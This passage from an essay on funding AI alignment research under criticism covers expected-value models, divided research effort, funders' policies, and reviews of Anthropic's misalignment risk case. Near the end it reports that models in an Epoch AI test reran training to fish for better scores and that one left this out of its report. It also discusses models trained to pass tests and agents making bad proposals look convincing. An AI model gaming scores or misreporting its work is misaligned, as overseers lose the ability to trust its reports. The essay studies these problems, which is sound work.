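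ARIA cancelled the experiments that might have changed its mind before anyone ran them, so its unchanged conviction is consistent with what it knew but is no evidence against the critics. A funder that cancels part of a programme can respond to new circumstances without giving up on an idea, but it may end up keeping the parts that were likely to succeed and dropping those that could have shown the idea to be wrong. ARIA kept the original thesis online, so anyone can see which demonstrations it gave up. It could also say when it will attempt them again. Ammann intends to return to physical systems as the tools mature, but the programme ends in 2027 and she has not decided whether to hold another call for applications that year.

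One existing project could test whether the critics are right about supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH has modelled parts of the pharmaceutical supply chain, after interviewing more than 80 people who work in it. The team could publish the limits within which it expects demand and delivery times to stay, then record for a year how often either went outside them and how much extra stock the guarantee required. The critics would be wrong if the limits nearly always held and the system still did better than current practice, and right if the limits often failed or were so wide that the only provably safe policy was to stock every warehouse to capacity.

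Hatfield-Dodds has also bet $10,000 against a proponent's $1,000 that nobody will make a mechanical lock with a valid proof that it can't be picked. For the proponent to win, at least three copies must exist by the end of 2026, and experts must have tried and failed to pick one by the end of 2027. At these odds, he breaks even with a 9 per cent chance of winning, so he need not be confident. Hatfield-Dodds also wins if nobody tries to build the lock, but that result would be very little evidence about whether the world can be modelled.

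## Deciding what to fund when no replacement is on offer

ARIA could move its £18 million to other work it was already funding. A funder who hears a good objection to an agenda may have no obvious alternative use for the money, and may be tempted to renew the grant for that reason. A short calculation shows when renewing is a mistake.

### A grant before and after an objection

Suppose a funder is considering one more grant for an alignment agenda. On a scale where leaving the money unspent is worth 0, she values success at 100 and thinks the grant has a 0.20 chance of producing it. She subtracts 4 for false assurance, the harm that follows if the work convinces people that an unsafe system is safe. That figure is an average, which already allows for the chance that no such harm occurs. If p is the chance of success, the grant is worth

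100p − 4,

which comes to 16.

A critic then raises an objection that persuades her to lower p to 0.05, so the grant is worth only 1. That is still better than nothing, so she would fund the agenda if it were the only candidate. But she could also pay a few people to look for new approaches. If they have about a 19 per cent chance of finding one that looks as good as the agenda did before the objection, their search is worth roughly 0.19 × 16, or 3. The next grant should go to them, even though nobody yet knows what they will find.

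With these numbers, the agenda beats the search if p is above 0.07, and beats leaving the money unspent if p is above 0.04. If the harm from false assurance is 6 instead of 4, the grant is worth −1, and she should refuse it even if nobody is available to run a search. Before the objection, the same change would only have lowered the grant's value from 16 to 14. Possible harm therefore matters most for agendas that are unlikely to succeed.

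Some objections also change how much harm the funder should expect from false assurance. She should lower her estimate if a critic shows that a method fails in ways everyone will notice, and raise it if the method can fail while seeming to work, as when a debater wins with an obfuscated argument.

A real funder could not measure any of these quantities well, but she can find out which one her decision depends on and spend her time on it.

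### Several grants, and money from other people

The value of a grant also depends on how much money the work already has. Suppose each further grant to the same line of work is worth half as much as the one before.

| Grant | Agenda before the objection | Agenda after the objection | Open search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

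A funder with four grants to give should at first give three to the agenda and one to the search for a replacement, because a first grant to the search is worth more than a fourth to the agenda. After the objection, she should give one to the agenda and three to the search. Both deserve some money before and after the objection.

Grants from other funders count too. If a company has already given the agenda the equivalent of the first three grants, the next grant is worth at most 2, and the funder should choose the search even if she thinks the objection is wrong.

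Halving is only an assumption, and it suits theoretical work better than large experiments. A team that needs an expensive computer may achieve nothing with half the money, in which case a small grant would be wasted.

### Paying for a test

The funder may doubt the objection as well as the agenda. Suppose she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the objection is fatal, so that the agenda cannot succeed, and a 25 per cent chance that the objection is mistaken, so that the old figure of 0.20 still holds. The overall chance of success is then 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, as before.

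Now suppose an experiment could settle the matter. If the objection turns out to be mistaken, she funds the agenda, which is worth 16. If it turns out to be fatal, she funds the search, which is worth 3. Before the experiment, she can expect

0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 3 = 6.25.

Without the experiment, she would fund the search and expect 3. The experiment is therefore worth up to 3.25 to her, slightly more than the search.

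Real experiments can give wrong results. If this one is right 80 per cent of the time, the agenda will pass 35 per cent of the time, and after a pass it will be worth about 7.4 instead of 16. The experiment is then worth about 1.55.

Testing an objection to an agenda can be worth funding even when the agenda itself is not. With false assurance at 6, the agenda has negative value, but a perfect test of the objection is still worth 2.75. So a funder who declines to give an agenda its ordinary grant may have good reason to pay for the experiment its critic asks for. The test is useful to her decision only if the result could change whom she funds.

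### Dividing the effort of a whole field

A single funder's choice also depends on what everyone else is working on. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher (1990) models scientists trying to find the structure of an important molecule by either of two methods. If they all choose the method with the better odds, many of them add very little and could have done more good with the other.

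Suppose twenty researchers can be divided between two methods. Given unlimited effort, method A has a 60 per cent chance of working and method B has 10 per cent. The first researcher on a method contributes half of its chance, and each further one contributes half of what remains. With n people, A's chance is 0.6 × (1 − ½ⁿ), and B's is 0.1 × (1 − ½ⁿ). Assume the two methods never both succeed, so their chances add. If all twenty work on A, the field has a 60 per cent chance of success. The best division puts eleven on A and nine on B, which raises the chance to 70 per cent.

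Kitcher found, surprisingly, that personal ambition can bring a field closer to the best division of researchers between methods. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone on the successful method is equally likely to win it. With all twenty researchers on A, each has a 3 per cent chance of the prize, while someone who moves to B alone has a 5 per cent chance. A second person also gains by moving, but a third would lose. The field ends up with eighteen on A and two on B, and a 67.5 per cent chance of solving the problem.

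This works only if researchers know both methods' chances of success and can see where everyone else is working. In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg (2011) ran simulations with less generous assumptions and, under some conditions, got the opposite of what the original model predicts. An alignment funder certainly doesn't know each method's chances. Kitcher's scientists also lose only time if a method fails, whereas a failed alignment method may create false assurance. An open search can be added to the model as a third method, but somebody has to guess how likely it is to succeed.

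Kevin Zollman asked how long a field should stay divided. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) opens with research on the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954, a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria were often the cause.

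In Zollman's model, scientists choose repeatedly between two methods without knowing which works better. Each uses the method she currently thinks is better, then revises her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. If everyone sees all the results, a few unlucky ones can lead the whole field to abandon the better method, and then nobody produces the data that could correct the mistake. Scientists who hear from only a few colleagues take longer to agree but are more often right. Stubbornness also makes the field less likely to abandon the better method too early. But if scientists are stubborn and also hear from only a few colleagues, they may not agree in any useful time.

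Suppose a good method has a 20 per cent chance of failing any one trial through bad luck. If one failure ends all work on it, that is also the chance that the field loses the method. The chance falls to 0.8 per cent if three teams each finish an independent trial before anyone gives up. However, three teams will then also spend time on each bad method.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later narrowed the result, finding that restricting communication helps only when learning is hard because there are few scientists, small samples or little difference between the methods. On easier problems, fields that share results freely do as well and reach an answer sooner. Alignment may well be a hard case, but that doesn't mean researchers should hide their results. A funder can keep several teams going by promising each one support for a fixed period,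 while their results stay open to everyone.

The ulcer researchers could tell when a treatment had failed, but an alignment method may seem to work when it does not. Continuing to support such a method gives more people time to trust it, and neither model includes that danger.

### Dismissed fields that came back

The histories of ulcer research and neural networks, which defenders of a troubled agenda often cite, show that a field can be wrong to give up. They don't show how often this happens, because people forget most of the fields that never recovered.

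A few famous revivals of dismissed research don't show how often dismissed research succeeds, and a funder needs that rate to decide whether to back an agenda. Suppose researchers have dismissed 200 lines of work over the years. A defender could name four famous revivals whether 4 of the 200 came back or 20, but the revival rate would be 2 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. If success is worth 100 and we subtract 4 for the harm of false assurance, an agenda with a 2 per cent chance of success is worth −2 and one with a 10 per cent chance is worth 6.

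To estimate it, someone would have to choose the cases before looking at how they ended. They could take every programme that a research council closed after a critical review in the 1970s and find out what became of each. They would also have to sort the cases by the kind of objection, because a field that lost its funding when it went out of fashion is more likely to recover than one whose methods faced a mathematical proof against them.

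The revival rate can also be biased the other way and underestimate how many dismissed ideas were good. If nobody continues the work, a dismissed field that would have succeeded after ten more years looks exactly like one that would have failed. One way to correct for this is to reopen a few closed cases deliberately. Google did this with cold fusion, the 1989 claim that a simple tabletop device could release nuclear energy. It funded a group of academic laboratories for several years, and in 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of the effect. Any list of second chances should include that result along with the ulcer case.

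### What funders say they do

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which later became MIRI's largest funder, called its approach "hits-based giving". It was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail, because it expected a small number of enormous successes to make up for many failures. It also said it would not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement. Its examples included the research that led to the contraceptive pill and to higher crop yields in poor countries. In a footnote it conceded that these examples might reflect some survivorship bias, and that one could ask how many projects had failed for each success.

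A funder like this would not reject an agenda merely because its chance of success had fallen to 5 per cent. Open Philanthropy considered two $1 million grants equally good when one was certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other had a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing. But if the second grant caused 100 deaths whenever it failed, it would prevent an expected net total of only 410 deaths (500 − 90), making the safe grant better. Open Philanthropy's advice to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best is therefore especially important in alignment, where a failed project can do more harm than no project.

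The organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, keeps the principle in *Hits-Based Giving* but is more guarded about it. Its staff suspect that their estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and they treat this as a practical reason to prefer less risky grants. They forecast each grant's odds of success and track the forecasts. They also name several disappointments, such as pandemic policy work after COVID-19 that led to little of the government spending it had sought.

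Two of Coefficient Giving's rules matter when a critique offers no alternative. First, a grant must reach a minimum expected return, so funding nothing is always an option and an application can be rejected without losing to a rival. Second, Coefficient Giving doesn't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. This is sensible for most projects but awkward for an open search, because nobody can describe an approach before finding it. The searchers could, for example, promise to list within eighteen months the best candidates they have found, each with the strongest objection they know of and a cheap first test.

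How a funder words its calls for proposals also affects who applies. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, issued in 2025 before the funder changed its name, listed research areas, with eligibility criteria and suggested projects for each. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* starts from two problems instead: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. An applicant with an unlisted approach can more easily fit it to a problem than to a research area, but a list of areas gives newcomers a better idea of where to start.

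In the first round of its Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. ARIA, by contrast, had planned to give £18 million to a single team. Small grants make sense if the first researcher on an approach contributes the most, as in the example with twenty researchers. But they add less variety if many of the projects rely on the same assumption.

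### What to ask of a critic

A funder cannot fairly demand a replacement from a critic, but she does need to know which claim the critic thinks is false. She can check the claim that a complete list of a model's features would not show whether it is dangerous, whereas "interpretability won't work" is too vague to check. She can also ask what experiment would distinguish the critic's view from the defenders', and what result would change the critic's mind. Barnes and Christiano provided nearly all of this when they described obfuscated arguments in debate, even though they had no fix.

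Critics can also help funders by giving probabilities. If nine out of ten projects in a field fail, a critic who predicts that all ten will fail is right nine times but doesn't help the funder choose among them. A critic who says which projects are much more likely to fail than others is more useful. The funder could record the critic's forecasts alongside those of the staff who recommend the grants, and after a few years the funder would know whose opinion to seek.

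Some objections are hard to put in this form through no fault of the critic. A proof of impossibility needs no experiment. There may be no safe way to test an objection about superintelligence, in which case the funder has to judge the argument itself. She might at least ask the critic which observations of present systems would make the worry somewhat more or less likely.

A critic also can't be much more precise than the people she criticises. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can verify or falsify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. If a company says only that it takes safety seriously, an outsider can fairly reply with an equally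 general doubt. The funder should ask the defenders for a precise claim before asking the critic for a precise objection.

A critic can usefully check other people's results without proposing a rival agenda. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is very small, and Navaie judged every paper himself, but even by his widest estimate, the share of papers with independent checks is below 28 per cent.

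### Funding a method and relying on it

A low chance of success can justify funding a method but not releasing a system that depends on it. If releasing a system would bring 1 unit of benefit and a failure would do 1,000 units of harm, release is justified only if the chance of failure is below one in a thousand. A method with a 5 per cent chance of being sound falls far short of that standard. Navaie argues more generally that safety claims should meet a stricter standard of evidence as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

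Anthropic had to make a judgement of this second kind about its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a chain of claims to support the view that misalignment in its models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up in all circumstances is "very unlikely". Four further claims support it, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training that these models received, and tests of their behaviour. Separately, these four support weaker conclusions, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

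Whether four modest findings add up to a strong one depends on how independent they are. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each finding cuts those odds by a factor of four. Four independent findings bring the probability of misalignment to 1 in 257, or about 0.4 per cent. If all four rest on one shared assumption, they may be worth no more than a single finding, which would leave the probability at 20 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues warn that researchers can become badly overconfident by treating such findings as independent, even if no piece of evidence is wrong.

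*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that the risk was low. The reviewers wrote it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

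Someone could accept Anthropic's conclusion that its current models pose little risk and still refuse to rely on its methods for later ones. The risk was low because the models' capabilities were limited, and that will not last, since Anthropic and its competitors are trying to make them more capable. METR's finding that the methods are inadequate is also a reason to spend more on detecting misalignment, because better methods would be very valuable and nobody has them. A funder who withdrew support because of that finding would be confusing the decision to fund the research with the decision to rely on it, as would a company that relied on the research for its next model because funders still considered it promising.

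METR's review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, described their review as "relatively lightweight", and gave Anthropic the right to veto or redact it. They say Anthropic redacted nothing and no conclusion changed. The reviewers could judge how much this alignment method had shown without designing a better one, but they needed to see the evidence, and more of it would have helped.

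### Whether AI can find the rivals

The open search was worth only 3 partly because new approaches are hard to find. If AI systems could do much of the searching, the same grant would pay for more of it, and the lack of an alternative would less often be an excuse for keeping a poor agenda.

AI speeds up some research. In a small trial reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. But the participants knew exactly what they were trying to improve and could measure it after each attempt, and someone looking for a new approach to alignment has neither advantage.

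In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

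Both models also wrote misleading reports. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 noted privately that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's report did not mention the repeats. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still fell short, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. Owen and Bye expect this to change, since progress has been very fast and models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Their result also covers only one human method, and other methods might not resemble it.

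Epoch AI's task had a score, so the researchers could discover that the reports were misleading. Much of alignment research has no such score. Bowkis and colleagues list tasks that people supervise badly, including deciding which research directions to pursue and judging whether a field's work is broad enough. If developers use human approval to train AI systems to do research, the mistakes that survive will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

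This affects how much work it takes to find a rival. Suppose AI agents propose 100 new approaches, of which 2 are good. A reviewer who accepts 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones will accept about 12, and roughly one in six of those will be good. If the agents learn to make bad proposals look convincing, so that she accepts 30 per cent of them, she will accept about 31, and only one in seventeen will be good. Proposals now take almost no effort to produce, but she has more than twice as many to follow up for the same two good ideas.

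A failed search by AI agents would also be hard to interpret. The no-alternatives argument treats a long and serious search that finds nothing as evidence for the existing approach. A company might run 10,000 copies of one model for a month and report that they found nothing better. But the copies share the same training and are likely to overlook the same things, so their failure may be closer to the failure of one researcher than of 10,000. A search by agents from several developers, with different starting assumptions, would be more convincing.

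For now, a funder can direct AI agents to the parts of the search where errors are easy to catch. A new debate protocol, for example, comes with definitions and a proof. If someone writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check it, and people only have to decide whether the definitions describe a realistic debate. A proposed test for hidden aims in a superintelligence has no comparable check, so people would have to review each proposal carefully, and the funder would do better to pay for reviewers first.
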